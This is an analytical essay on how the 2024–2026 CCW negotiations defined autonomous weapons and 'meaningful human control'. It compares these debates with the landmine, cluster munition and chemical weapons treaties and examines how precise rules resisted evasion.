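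Armed forces are also used to adjusting control to the circumstances. Horowitz and Scharre describe a fighter pilot who has seconds to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range and relies completely on sensors and computers for information. They consider the pilot to be still in control. They count at least 30 countries with defences that automatically fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft. People control these defences by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch the system on and watching in case they need to switch it off.

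Existing law may settle part of the question of timing. Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object the weapon selects, so nobody can fully meet it when activating the weapon. If that is right, some verification must happen after activation, but someone still has to work out how much of it a machine may do.

Practice could make the meaning of "human control" clearer over time. Crootof expects this to happen if states consider human control when they review the legality of new weapons. These reviews contribute less than they might, because other states can't learn from the ones that governments keep secret. Mako reports that the European Defence Fund makes meaningful human control over lethal decisions a condition of its funding, so somebody presumably has to decide whether projects meet it.

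The same flexibility makes a control requirement easier to evade. Whether a commander had enough control depends on the orders, the intelligence and the search area in a particular attack, and outsiders seldom know these details. A government can say after any strike that its control was sufficient. Outsiders can at least compare a definition with a weapon's published specifications, although the specifications don't show how far an army lets the weapon operate by itself.

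Still, a government that claims sufficient control has accepted that the duty applies, so others can ask it to explain a strike. They cannot do that once it has defined its munition out of the rule. This helps only if the government has to answer. Treating control as a matter of degree probably makes agreement easier among governments that want one, but it also lets the others sign without changing what they do.

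### Leaving the word open on purpose

Campaigners knew that "meaningful" was imprecise. As Crootof recounts, Article 36 thought any adjective before "human control" would be ambiguous, and preferred "meaningful" because it was general and suggested human meaning instead of an administrative procedure. UNIDIR saw an advantage in a common language that governments and the public could use regardless of their technical knowledge.

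Crootof even suggests that the principle's imprecision may be its strength. States often find it easier to agree on a broad statement first and work out its meaning later. For example, they could all declare that everyone has a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. An imprecise term can also apply to weapons that nobody has invented yet.

The law of war already contains many such terms, including "feasible" precautions, "excessive" civilian harm and the bans on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or cause "superfluous injury". These standards settle extreme cases and leave room for honest disagreement about the rest. Crootof gives the example of anti-personnel landmines, which campaigners considered inherently indiscriminate. The United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not. Open standards are useful, but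 in this case the general rule did not end the argument, and many states turned to a specific ban.

Human Rights Watch (2016) pointed to other branches of law that treat control as a threshold for liability or as part of a duty to prevent harm. Zamani doubts that these precedents carry over to the battlefield. Courts use tests of "effective" or "overall" control to decide whether a state is responsible for what a private group did. Zamani thinks such a test suits the rules and institutions around a weapon better than it suits the decisions of someone in combat.

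Crootof would keep the term open but limit how states may interpret it, so that no reading of "control" weakens distinction, proportionality or precautions. If a precision-guided munition would endanger fewer civilians than a bomber with a crew, a commander should not have to send the bomber for the sake of more human control. This limit guards against readings that are too strict, but not against State Z's, which is too loose.

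Panama expected human control to help settle questions of legal blame, but Crootof warns against relying on it for that. An informed, well-trained operator might launch a thoroughly tested weapon that does something unforeseen and terrible. In Crootof's view, nobody would be criminally liable, because international criminal law requires a wilful act. Crootof proposes a separate system of liability and compensation, which would be needed however states defined control.

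### What "excessive" has that "control" lacks

The comparison with "excessive" and "feasible" has a weakness. Those words are vague on paper, but commanders, military lawyers and judges have applied them to many attacks and share some sense of what a reasonable officer would do. "Meaningful human control" is not a recognised military term, as Zamani notes, and there is no comparable body of cases on how much control is enough.

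According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC told the GGE that the draft's control measures reflect what militaries already do with any weapon, including existing autonomous ones. The ICRC has a fair point that the measures have precedent, since militaries have long restricted where and when their forces may fire. But states that agree to limit the area in which a weapon may operate must still decide how large that area may be.

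Existing practice also comes mainly from the easier cases. According to the ICRC, militaries already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent and often under human supervision. Agreement among officers on how to control a gun on the open sea gives little guidance on how to control a munition that searches for lorries near a village.

Letting practice decide carries a further danger. *Meaning-less Human Control* catalogued automated and autonomous features in 28 air defence systems, and examined how people and machines interacted in four that had been involved in failures. It concluded that such systems have created an unspoken norm under which a reduced role for operators counts as "appropriate", and that this norm undermines the attempt to write meaningful human control into law. Horowitz and Scharre had written in their primer that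 defences of this type operated for decades without raising significant questions about whether they were appropriate. Yet a footnote in the same primer cites, as a real example of the accountability gap, an American Patriot system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed the pilots.

In Just Security, Trabucco proposes that states and militaries specify who exercises judgement, where and when. A treaty could specify much of this, but how much judgement is enough would still depend on practice. To develop a shared practice, governments would have to show one another the limits they set on real weapons.

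## Whether a control requirement can do without a definition

Campaigners offered the control requirement as a way to avoid defining autonomous weapons, but most definitions already refer to the human role. Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that their key feature is usually the weapon's ability to select and engage targets without human intervention. Anyone applying such a definition must decide which human acts count as intervention.

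The control requirement can look circular. A weapon counts as autonomous if it attacks without human intervention, and the rule is that every autonomous weapon must stay under human control. If intervention and control mean the same thing, a weapon with enough control would no longer be autonomous, so any weapon the rule still covered would break it whenever someone used it. The requirement would then ban the whole class, including the naval guns that many of its supporters want to keep. Stretching "intervention" to cover every human act doesn't help either, because somebody always programs and launches the weapon, so no weapon would count as autonomous.

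The usual way to avoid this circularity is to separate carrying out an attack from setting its limits. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the chair's draft from that December, described an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages a target without a human operator intervening "in the execution of these tasks". It added that a system still counts as autonomous if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. A commander who sends a loitering munition to search 30 square kilometres for radars doesn't intervene when it picks one out, but does control where it looks, for how long and for what. The weapon can therefore meet the definition and still be under human control.

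This only works if people can tell where setting the limits ends and selecting a target begins. In military doctrine, as Sari describes it, staff select targets through a long process of narrowing down candidates and approving some of them. An autonomous weapon does only the last part of this process, finding a member of a category that a person has chosen. Because "select" is ambiguous, Sari would look instead at how the operator and the system divide the work.

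A weapon that did the whole job of targeting would need computing power close to that of a military intelligence centre, which Sari considers unrealistic for now. People most often cite the Turkish Kargu-2 munition as an example of such a weapon. A panel reporting to the UN Security Council linked it to attacks on retreating forces in Libya in 2020, but Sari argues that the panel's account doesn't establish that the munition developed and validated its own targets.

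Some delegations wanted to build a quality standard into the definition. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning session on 31 August 2026, South Africa proposed to define the weapon as one that can "positively" identify a target. Norway sympathised, but replied that the change might leave weapons that identify targets less reliably outside the rules, even though they are more worrying.

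Cuba's proposal would have had the opposite effect. It would have excluded a system from the definition only if humans exercised control and judgement throughout the weapon's life, including during target selection and attack. An owner could use an exclusion only by doing what the rule already requires, so evasion would be pointless. But the scope of the rule would then depend on the quality of control, as with the "nominal human input" clause of 2024.

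### The dispute over paragraph 25

The characterisation was in paragraph 25 of the GGE's draft report. Norway and Pakistan told the session that it created no obligations and only identified the weapons under discussion. Pakistan added that no instrument under the CCW had begun with a perfect description of its subject. States still spent most of Monday 31 August and part of Tuesday on this paragraph, of the roughly 30 hours left for the entire report. The ICRC had called the characterisation "the foundation for all subsequent provisions", which explains why states spent so long on it. The draft followed the weak version of the control requirement, in which the duties apply only to weapons that the characterisation covers.

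The draft covered systems that "can" identify, select and engage a target. India and Israel preferred "designed to", and Israel argued that treaties usually define weapons by their intended use. Norway replied that intent is hard to prove and that designers mostly want a weapon to produce some physical effect, not specifically to kill people. Switzerland feared that the change would shift attention from what a system can do to what its makers say it is for.

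The chair then tried a more neutral wording, in which the components operate together "to" identify a target. The United Nations transcript for 1 September records that Israel and Greece liked this version, but Britain, Germany, Canada and others wanted to restore "can". The choice matters for a gun with an automatic mode, because such a gun "can" attack by itself even while its crew are aiming it by hand.

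States also disagreed about whether a weapon had to kill to be covered. Russia wanted the opening sentence to cover only systems "causing death to a person", because the GGE's mandate concerns lethal weapons. India insisted on "with lethal force". According to the United Nations transcript of Monday's afternoon session, Panama asked whether a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb would then fall outside the text. Norway objected that nobody would know whether a weapon met a definition based on actual deaths until someone had fired it.

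Switzerland suggested "force" without "lethal", which Norway, Canada, Belgium and Denmark could accept. Australia thought "lethal force" would cause no problems, because under another subparagraph a lethal system still fell within the characterisation even when its users only injured people or destroyed objects.

### When a person has already chosen the target

The hardest argument was about an exclusion that the chair introduced in March 2026. It places a system outside the characterisation when "the personnel planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack" determine its specific target. Brazil understood this as a way to spare fire-and-forget missiles, which armed forces have long had. In Sari's view, such a missile selects nothing, because people have found, checked and approved the target before launch. The missile may use a sensor to hit more accurately, but it does not choose between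 candidates.

By June the exclusion also covered a "group of targets". The preceding sentence in the draft kept a system inside the characterisation if people had set only the characteristics of its potential targets. Pakistan pointed out that officers usually define groups by their characteristics. If "tanks in this district" counted as a group, the exclusion would cancel the preceding sentence, and the text would not cover the munitions that had prompted the talks. The ICRC had the same worry and asked for "group of specific targets" instead of "specific group of targets". The chair kept the original order because a collection of individually specific targets would make the word "group" unnecessary.

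After talking to the chair, Norway gave examples of its understanding. An operator who picks out one enemy vehicle by its licence plate has determined a specific target. An operator who picks a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road has determined a specific group, even without singling out each tank, because the tanks are together in place and time. A weapon sent after either would fall outside the characterisation. But if the operator names three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield, a weapon sent after all three would fall within the characterisation.

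That result is a little odd, because the operator knows more about the three combatants than about any single tank in the convoy. On Norway's reading, the operator could presumably also avoid the characterisation by sending a separate munition after each combatant, although the human decisions would be the same. The reading makes more sense if the real concern is how far a weapon travels and how much can change on the way.

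Brazil feared that the exclusion would cover a munition that has been given its target but circles for hours or days before striking. A fire-and-forget missile flies for a short time, so its operator has a fair idea of the conditions in which it will hit. After a long search, conditions may be quite different from what the operator expected. Brazil therefore wanted to exclude a system only if people had also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement. Ireland called the exclusion a "loophole" because the operator's assessment gets less reliable the longer the weapon operates.

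The chair offered "the moment of engagement". Britain preferred "circumstances" and the United States "the timing of attack". Singapore objected that nobody can determine circumstances, since the weather may change and the enemy may react. It proposed that personnel only "take into account the anticipated circumstances". Brazil replied that this would defeat the purpose, because a government could exclude a weapon after naming a target even if it could not predict the conditions of the strike. Israel opposed the reference to the moment of engagement. It thought the essential question was who determined the target, and that a person who had done so had already made the critical judgement.

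China had a different objection. It said that armies have used passively activated weapons since the First World War, and that the operators of these weapons cannot know in advance when they will engage. If the exclusion required people to determine that moment, China argued, the characterisation would cover many weapons that are not autonomous. China is right that whoever lays a mine cannot know when it will explode. But that person doesn't know which vehicle or ship will set it off either, so the mine would usually fail the exclusion even without the extra condition, and keeping mines out of the characterisation would require another reason.

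### What states adopted and what it leaves open

The adopted paragraph 25, which Sari quotes in EJIL: Talk!, describes a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results, and of doing so "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Before the adoption, the chair read out the group's understanding of these words. According to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, "is capable of" applies to everything after it, including how the weapon engages its target. A weapon is therefore covered if it can kill without intervention, whatever its designers intended and whether or not anyone dies in a particular attack.

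The chair also said that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. If people give the system only a class of targets and it decides which members to attack, the system still falls within the characterisation. This answers the points raised by Pakistan and the ICRC, though a government could later give a chair's statement less weight than the adopted text. The chair's explanation also casts some doubt on Norway's last example, since A, B and C are arguably a grouping that personnel have determined. None of the understandings the chair recorded that day addressed Brazil's question of how long a munition may search.

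Sari finds a new uncertainty in "operating together". Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which on Sari's reading meant parts that a weapon needs to work. A military weather station can send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so on that reading the station was not part of the weapon. The chair thought the new words conveyed the same meaning. Sari doubts this, because parts can operate together in a much looser arrangement.

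In a modern network, one sensor may spot a possible target, a second may confirm it and a third unit may fire. These roles can change during a battle, so people can't always tell in advance which combination forms the autonomous weapon. The word "capable" widens the class further. Read literally, it might include a sensor or an analysis program just because it could contribute to an attack. States party to Additional Protocol I might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not itself a weapon. Sari doesn't think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether states intended it.

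The characterisation also combines two tests. Its opening sentence is about what a machine can do, but the exclusion is about what people did before a particular attack, so the same weapon may be covered on one mission and not on the next. An example from Sari's work on target selection is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. It selects nothing when its operator fires it at one known radar, but it begins to select targets when the operator widens the settings so that it can lock on to any radar of a certain class within an area. A purely technical definition would treat the two launches alike.

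### Five weapons under both approaches

The table shows how the adopted characterisation and a control duty for all weapons (the strong version) apply to five cases. The answers about the characterisation assume that the exclusion has no time condition.

| Case | Inside the characterisation? | What the strong duty would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's defence gun in automatic mode | Probably | When the crew switch it on, and what it may fire at |
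| Munition given an area and a target class | Yes | The area, the search time and what the commander knows |
| Munition given one vehicle | No | How long it searches, and whether anyone can call it off |
| Naval mine | Disputed | Where it lies, for how long, and what can set it off |
| Piloted strike on a target proposed by software | No | Whether someone has properly checked the proposal |

A gun such as the Phalanx can shoot at aircraft as well as missiles, so it is presumably capable of killing. Its crew switch it on but do not choose which missile it hits, so the exclusion does not apply. Czechia had warned against a text that automatically covered such defensive systems. Norway did not mind covering them, because it thought they raised no particular concerns about human control. A navy that already limits its guns to incoming threats on the open sea would have to change little under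 either approach.

The clearest case is a munition that is given an area and a target class. Israel's Harpy flies to an area, compares the radar signals it detects with a library of hostile ones, and attacks a match without human approval. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a more troubling example from about two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants in a field near Bakhmut in Ukraine. The drones' maker said that AI had identified the targets and that "everything will be dead" in the selected area. Taken literally, this means the area largely served as the target profile. The characterisation would cover the swarm, but only a duty of control would lead anyone to ask what its commander knew about who was in the field.

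The munition with one preselected vehicle as its target is the reverse of the naval gun, because it falls outside the characterisation but may raise serious concerns. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out that a person who preselects a target can fully verify it before deploying the weapon, which is a good reason to treat the case more leniently. But if the munition finds the right lorry six hours later, parked outside a school, the expected harm to civilians is quite different, even though the operator identified the target correctly. Under the weak version of the control requirement, the new duties would not apply to this munition, though a state would still have to obey the existing rules on precautions and proportionality.

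Naval mines are harder to classify. Sari reports that states in the GGE widely regard mines as outside the characterisation, partly because the CCW already has a protocol on them. But that protocol applies to mines on land, so it does not explain why an anti-ship mine should be outside. Sari also argues, much as Taddeo and Blanchard did, that a typical mine merely reacts to its victim. This fits a mine that explodes when any hull touches it, but it fits less well for one triggered only by the engine noise of one type of warship, since the Harpy does something similar with radar signals. The strong duty would cover both kinds of mine, so a navy would have to justify where it laid them and how long they remained active.

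### Software that only recommends

The two approaches differ most over piloted strikes in which a decision-support system proposes a target, someone approves it, and a pilot drops the bomb. SIPRI concluded that the characterisation in the rolling text would not cover such AI-enabled systems, although some argue that they raise similar legal and ethical concerns. SIPRI cites Israel's reported use of such software to inform targeting decisions in Gaza.

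Keeping this software out has a sensible legal basis. Sari distinguishes a program that informs a decision to use force from a weapon that applies force itself, and the rules on weapons apply only to the weapon. Australia understood that the text was not meant to capture systems that only give information to an autonomous weapon. The phrase "operating together" may blur that distinction. A program that passes targets directly to an autonomous munition could count as one of the weapon's components, but the same program would not if it sent the targets to an officer who passed them to a pilot, however quickly the officer approved them.

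The exclusion could have a similar effect even without a pilot. Software might recommend a particular lorry, an officer might approve it within seconds, and a munition might then find and strike it. If the officer's approval means that personnel have "determined" the specific target, the arrangement falls outside the characterisation. The exclusion as states discussed it required people to determine the target but set no standard for how carefully they had to do so. An army could then turn the target classes that had worried some governments into lists of individual targets and have someone sign them.

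The strong duty covers this arrangement. Officers could still use recommendations, but someone would have to know enough about the proposed target, and be free enough to reject it, for the decision to count as their own.

### What a control requirement would still have to specify

A duty that covers all weapons therefore doesn't need a definition of an autonomous weapon, but it must still specify the event it applies to. The most obvious candidate is an attack, because IHL already places duties on those who plan or decide on one. Lawyers would still argue about when an attack begins, especially if a munition searches for hours, but they already do, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the weapon is "automatic" or "autonomous".

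The duty would also need a limit on how early in the targeting process it applies. A program that nominates a house for bombing clearly affects the decision to attack. A weather station probably does not, and a program that translates intercepted messages is somewhere in between. If the duty covered every contribution, it would have the same difficulty that Sari found in "operating together". It might be better to limit the duty to software that proposes particular people or objects as targets, or that helps decide whether they are lawful ones. That is also a definition, but it describes a task in the targeting process, so nobody has to decide how autonomous the software is.

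A treaty would also have to state which attacks need detailed measures such as a limit on search time. Such a limit makes no sense for an aimed rifle shot, but it may be the most important safeguard for a munition that finds its own target. The criteria could be whether a person has chosen the particular target and how much may change before the weapon strikes. The munition with one vehicle would then need a time limit if it could search all day, but probably not if it struck within a minute.

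This test still requires states to decide which weapons the limits on search time cover, and a government could still try to classify its own weapons as exempt. Less would be lost, though, because an exempt weapon would remain subject to the general duty, whereas a weapon outside the GGE's characterisation is subject to none of the duties attached to it.

The strong duty is hard to obtain in the CCW, where the talks concern only lethal autonomous weapons. Norway's approach comes closest within that mandate. Norway wanted the broadest possible characterisation, with separate rules for the different risks, because states can easily narrow a definition later but find it hard to widen one. It nevertheless accepted the exclusion to reach a compromise. It was partly reassured by another subparagraph, which lets states revisit the characterisation and add or remove types of weapon in later negotiations.

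## How earlier weapons treaties dealt with the same problem

States argued over landmines in the 1990s much as they now argue over autonomous weapons, and the landmine case shows that a rule about conduct can fail as badly as a definition. The CCW's first mines protocol, from 1980, mostly regulated how armies used mines, and it did little good. Pakistan's delegate said in May 1996 that reckless mine-laying had been at its worst after it took effect, according to the CCW Review Conference's *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996). Many governments and armed groups outside the protocol ignored its rules, some of its parties broke them, and it didn't cover civil wars, where much of the harm occurred.

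### A loose definition with exact conditions

The parties replaced the 1980 rules with *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), or Amended Protocol II. It defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. Maslen and Herby (1998), who worked for the ICRC, recount in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that the ICRC strongly opposed this phrase because it feared that owners would claim some other "primary" purpose for an obvious anti-personnel mine. Twenty states, including the United States and Britain, stated for the record that "primarily" only meant that an anti-vehicle mine did not become an anti-personnel mine just because it had an anti-handling device, which sets the mine off if someone tampers with it.

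Britain's HB876 tested the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The JP233 airfield-attack system scattered these small munitions to keep people away from the target. Corporate Watch's *Magazine Issue 3* (1997), a campaigning publication, quoted an official line that the HB876 was not an anti-personnel mine, and blamed Britain for the word "primarily" in the definition. Hansard (1997) records that in June 1997, soon after a change of government, a defence minister told Parliament that the HB876 was an anti-personnel mine under the amended protocol. The definition did cover the weapon in the end, so the case is only weak evidence of a loophole, but coverage depended on the government's willingness to read the definition that way.

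The protocol's conditions of use are much more exact. An army may lay ordinary anti-personnel mines only in a marked area that soldiers monitor and that is fenced or otherwise closed to civilians, and it must clear them before it abandons the area. Elsewhere it must generally use mines that destroy themselves, and no more than 10% may fail to do so within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs down, so that at most 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

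States found ways to soften these conditions too. A government could delay meeting the limits for its existing mines by up to nine years, and Mexico complained that this legitimised the use of those stocks for a decade. For anti-vehicle mines delivered by aircraft or artillery, the protocol requires similar mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and China declared on the day of adoption that this did not prohibit mines without them. The conditions also depend on definitions. For example, a mine that a land-based launcher throws less than 500 metres does not count as "remotely delivered".

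The numerical limits still had some effect. Pakistan froze a programme of remotely delivered mines because it judged they would not meet the technical requirements. Britain's defence ministry and the manufacturer assessed the HB876 against the limits, a government research agency validated the manufacturer's tests, and the ministry put unclassified versions of the reports in Parliament's libraries. These checks were hardly independent, but outsiders could at least examine the results, which they cannot do when a government keeps its weapons reviews secret.

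The protocol provides for annual reports and consultation but no inspections. Belgium warned that without verification and punishment, states could avoid their new obligations whenever they wished. In 2025 the United Kingdom told the parties that a state it did not name had serious questions to answer about reports of drones dropping mines on civilians in Ukraine.

### What tests can establish

Testers can check a numerical limit, but a strict one takes many trials. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of mines fail takes 29 trials without a failure, and the limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Testing the self-destruct mechanism and the backup separately would take far fewer trials, but multiplying their failure rates gives the correct combined rate only if the two fail independently.

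The United States ran more than enough trials. According to the White House's *Landmines and Anti-Tank Munitions* (1997), only one of 32,000 anti-personnel mines had missed its self-destruct time, by an hour. The record from the 1991 Gulf War looks worse. *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, by the American watchdog group POGO, cites figures from Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). The claimed failure rate implied about 12 duds among some 118,000 self-destructing mines, but a clearance contractor found 1,977 in one of seven sectors in Kuwait.

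The Department of Defense disputed the audit as inaccurate and speculative, and a heading in GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) describes the effect of these mines in the war as "unknown". Even if the count is right, it is about 1.7% of all the mines, within the protocol's later 10% limit, and many of the duds may have had dead batteries. The count does suggest that test results can be far too optimistic, but only because there was a claimed rate to compare it with.

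Better evidence comes from cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over an area. During negotiations on a new treaty in 2007, some states wanted to exempt bomblets that had self-destruct mechanisms or failed less than 1% of the time. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) studied the bomblet widely considered the most reliable of this kind. Most sources put its failure rate below 1%, but at three sites in southern Lebanon where Israel had used it in 2006, the rates were 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%.

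Part of the explanation is that testers had fired the bomblets at hard ground, where nearly all of them exploded on impact. In Norway's trials, only 35 of more than 9,300 self-destruct devices were needed, and one in four of those failed, according to a presentation by Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance organisation. In Lebanon, King and colleagues also found bomblets in which the same damage had disabled both the impact fuze and the self-destruct mechanism, so the two did not fail independently.

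Some sources quoted an even lower figure for the M85 bomblet, a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%. This rate left out duds that had not armed, although tests showed that rough handling could arm them and set them off. An owner can therefore get around a numerical limit by redefining what counts as a failure. King and colleagues concluded that nobody could accurately assess compliance with a maximum failure rate.

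### Bans that depend on a definition

After the disappointing result of 1996, Canada invited governments that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines to negotiate outside the CCW. Parties to the resulting Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 promise never to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer these mines, so the treaty's reach depends almost entirely on how it defines them. Austria's first draft copied the protocol's definition, including the word "primarily". Governments were about evenly split on whether to amend the definition, but opinion shifted, and Austria's second draft replaced the word with an explicit exemption for anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices.

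The United States then tried to use that exemption. Its "mixed" systems scatter anti-tank mines together with anti-personnel mines, which stop enemy soldiers from removing the anti-tank mines. According to *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices*, a Human Rights Watch fact sheet, the American delegation proposed to allow these systems under the definition of an anti-handling device. The other negotiators refused. The White House fact sheet still called the anti-personnel mines "anti-handling devices", but then gave test results for "APL", the usual abbreviation for anti-personnel landmines. The United States did not sign the treaty. Human Rights Watch notes that when the Clinton administration promised to stop using anti-personnel mines, it exempted those in mixed systems.

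This attempt to game the definition failed largely because of the voting rules. The conference could decide by a two-thirds majority, whereas in the CCW a single government can block a text. The negotiators got a stricter definition, but the United States did not sign. By the end of the signing conference, 121 other governments had.

The new definition also left room for dispute. The negotiators understood that an anti-vehicle mine counts as an anti-personnel mine if an innocent act can set it off, and nobody objected when Australia asked the conference to record this. Human Rights Watch later complained that few governments had publicly acknowledged the point. It listed many mines whose status was in doubt, including an Argentine anti-vehicle mine that uses an anti-personnel mine as its trigger. Some governments have read the treaty as covering only mines designed for a person to detonate,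 while others include any mine that a person can detonate. The GGE had nearly the same argument in 2026 over the words "designed to" and "can".

A ban on possession is easier to check than a rule on use, because parties should have none of the banned weapons in their depots beyond a few kept for training. Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty must report their stocks, destroy them within four years and accept fact-finding missions if others doubt their compliance. A party that wants mines again has little room to reinterpret the treaty, but it can withdraw. Several have done so, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK stands by landmine ban as NATO allies withdraw*.

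The Convention on Cluster Munitions (Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008) also bans a class of weapon, but it excludes munitions that meet five technical criteria. The munition must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each heavier than four kilograms. Each submunition must be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and must have an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The treaty sets no maximum failure rate. An inspector could check most of the criteria by taking the munition apart, and no test result could exempt the M85, because bomblets of its type weigh about 300 grams.

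A sensor-fused weapon meets the requirement to detect and engage a single target, but it was also Article 36's main example of a weapon whose user may not know what it will hit. A shell carrying two heavy submunitions of this kind can satisfy all five criteria. Negotiators worried about duds and wide-area effects therefore favoured weapons that find their own targets, which shows that technical criteria can work well against one danger while encouraging another.

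Lithuania has since left the convention. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) disputes the claim in Lithuania's withdrawal notice that newer safety and self-destruct mechanisms reduce the humanitarian problem. It calculates that even a 1% failure rate would have left roughly 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon in 2006. Lithuania could not rely on this claim while it was a party, because the convention does not exempt a munition for better reliability alone.

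### A rule based on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines chemical weapons by their intended use, because a simple list of banned substances would have included chemicals with peaceful uses. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water, but armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. The convention's second article counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds types and quantities consistent with that purpose. This definition also covers newly invented poisons. The convention does list particular chemicals to guide declarations and inspections, but the lists don't limit the ban.

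The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so a government can try to get around it by claiming a permitted purpose, such as law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, and more than a hundred hostages died. In 2021 the convention's parties voted to treat spraying such drugs into the air as inconsistent with law enforcement. Without a body that could make this decision, each government would have continued to judge for itself whether its purposes were permitted.

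The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent organisation in The Hague that receives declarations and inspects stocks and factories. By 2023 it had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members had declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stocks, but its air force later dropped chlorine, according to the organisation's investigators. The investigators could still name the user, which no body under Amended Protocol II has the power to do.

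### Comparing these rules with a control requirement

In these treaties, how exact a rule was mattered more than whether it covered conduct or objects. The words "primarily" in a definition and "to the extent feasible" in a condition of use both left room for evasion. Limits of four kilograms or 30 days left much less room. The control measures before the GGE contain no thresholds, so they are closer to the looser phrases. The table shows how each kind of rule might apply to a loitering munition. The rules in it are invented, except for the control requirement, which paraphrases the GGE's drafts.

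| Kind of rule | Rule for a loitering munition | What a checker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | No party may own one that selects its own target | The munition and its software |
| Numerical condition | At most 1 in 1,000 may still be able to attack an hour after launch | About 3,000 trials without a failure, in realistic conditions |
| Control requirement | Users must be able to anticipate and limit its effects | The orders, settings and intelligence for each attack |
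| Purpose | No party may hold one intended for use without human control | Stocks, plans and training records, and an institution entitled to see them |

A purpose test would be hard to apply to autonomous weapons. The quantity of a chemical helps to show its purpose, and chlorine in artillery shells is not meant for cleaning swimming pools. But a commander could use the same stock of munitions carefully or carelessly, so its size would not show how it will be used.

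The rule requiring minefields to be fenced may be the most useful precedent for a control requirement. It sets no failure rate, but it requires armies to do things that an outsider can see, and the protocol specifies the minimum size of the warning signs. If a control requirement named particular acts, such as setting a boundary before launch, it could also become easier to check without a single maximum search time for all weapons.

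The comparison covers only four treaties, and their wording was just one influence on what happened. Maslen and Herby partly credit the mine ban to media attention after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. The numerical limits also concern how reliably a device shuts itself down. That is a simpler task than recognising a target, and it doesn't show whether a commander used good judgement.

Mines and bomblets also leave evidence. King and colleagues could estimate the M85 bomblet's failure rate because the duds were still lying in Lebanese fields a year later. But the crater left by an autonomous weapon doesn't show how long the weapon had been searching or what its commander knew. Amended Protocol II deals with a similar problem by requiring armies to record where they lay mines, how many, of what type and when. For an autonomous weapon, a similar record would list the search area, the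 time limit and the target profile, which investigators could compare with the place where it struck.

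## What happened to the control wording in the negotiations of 2024 to 2026

If the dispute over definitions has only moved to the word "control", we should see governments repeatedly asking for wording that leaves their own practice alone, and the drafts becoming looser as they get it. The GGE's drafts are a good record for checking this. In 2023 the CCW parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026), without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group then met formally for 30 days over three years. For most of that time it worked on a single document, the rolling text of its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch.

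The table follows the main provision on the human role.

| Version | Wording on the human role | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 rolling text | A ban on systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement | Starting point |
| 18 December 2025 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" | A requirement had replaced the ban |
| July 2026 draft report | Human judgement and control "are needed" | "Context-appropriate" had gone, and so had the restriction on targets |
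| Chair's suggestions, August 2026 | "Control and human judgment" are needed, and people exercise control "directly or indirectly" | The order had changed, and the cap on engagements had gone |
| Report adopted on 4 September 2026 | "Control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict | Wording on ethics, predictability and reliability had gone |

### From a ban to a requirement

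According to Digital Watch, the 2024 text included a prohibition on systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. Under such a ban, a government that could not show enough human control over a weapon would not be allowed to use it.

The chair revised the text in November 2024 and again in March and May 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), the chair also submitted a background paper on context-appropriate human judgement and control and the weapon's critical functions. At the September session, delegations were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgement and control" meant, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports.

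The GGE on LAWS text of 18 December no longer contained the 2024 ban on weapons operating without appropriate control. It stated that control "is needed", but its prohibitions covered other faults, mainly effects that users cannot anticipate and limit. Suppose an army sends a munition to circle over empty desert for a day and attack any tank it finds, with no way to contact it after launch. If the commander has good reason to expect no civilians there, the effects are foreseeable and the December prohibition doesn't apply. Under the 2024 ban, a lawyer would also have had to ask whether a day without contact meant the munition was operating without appropriate control.

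The December text opened with a note that the group had "provisionally found consensus" on its wording, though no part was final until the whole text was agreed. But within three months the United States was rejecting the term "human control", and Germany later told the group that the compromise had not worked for all delegations.

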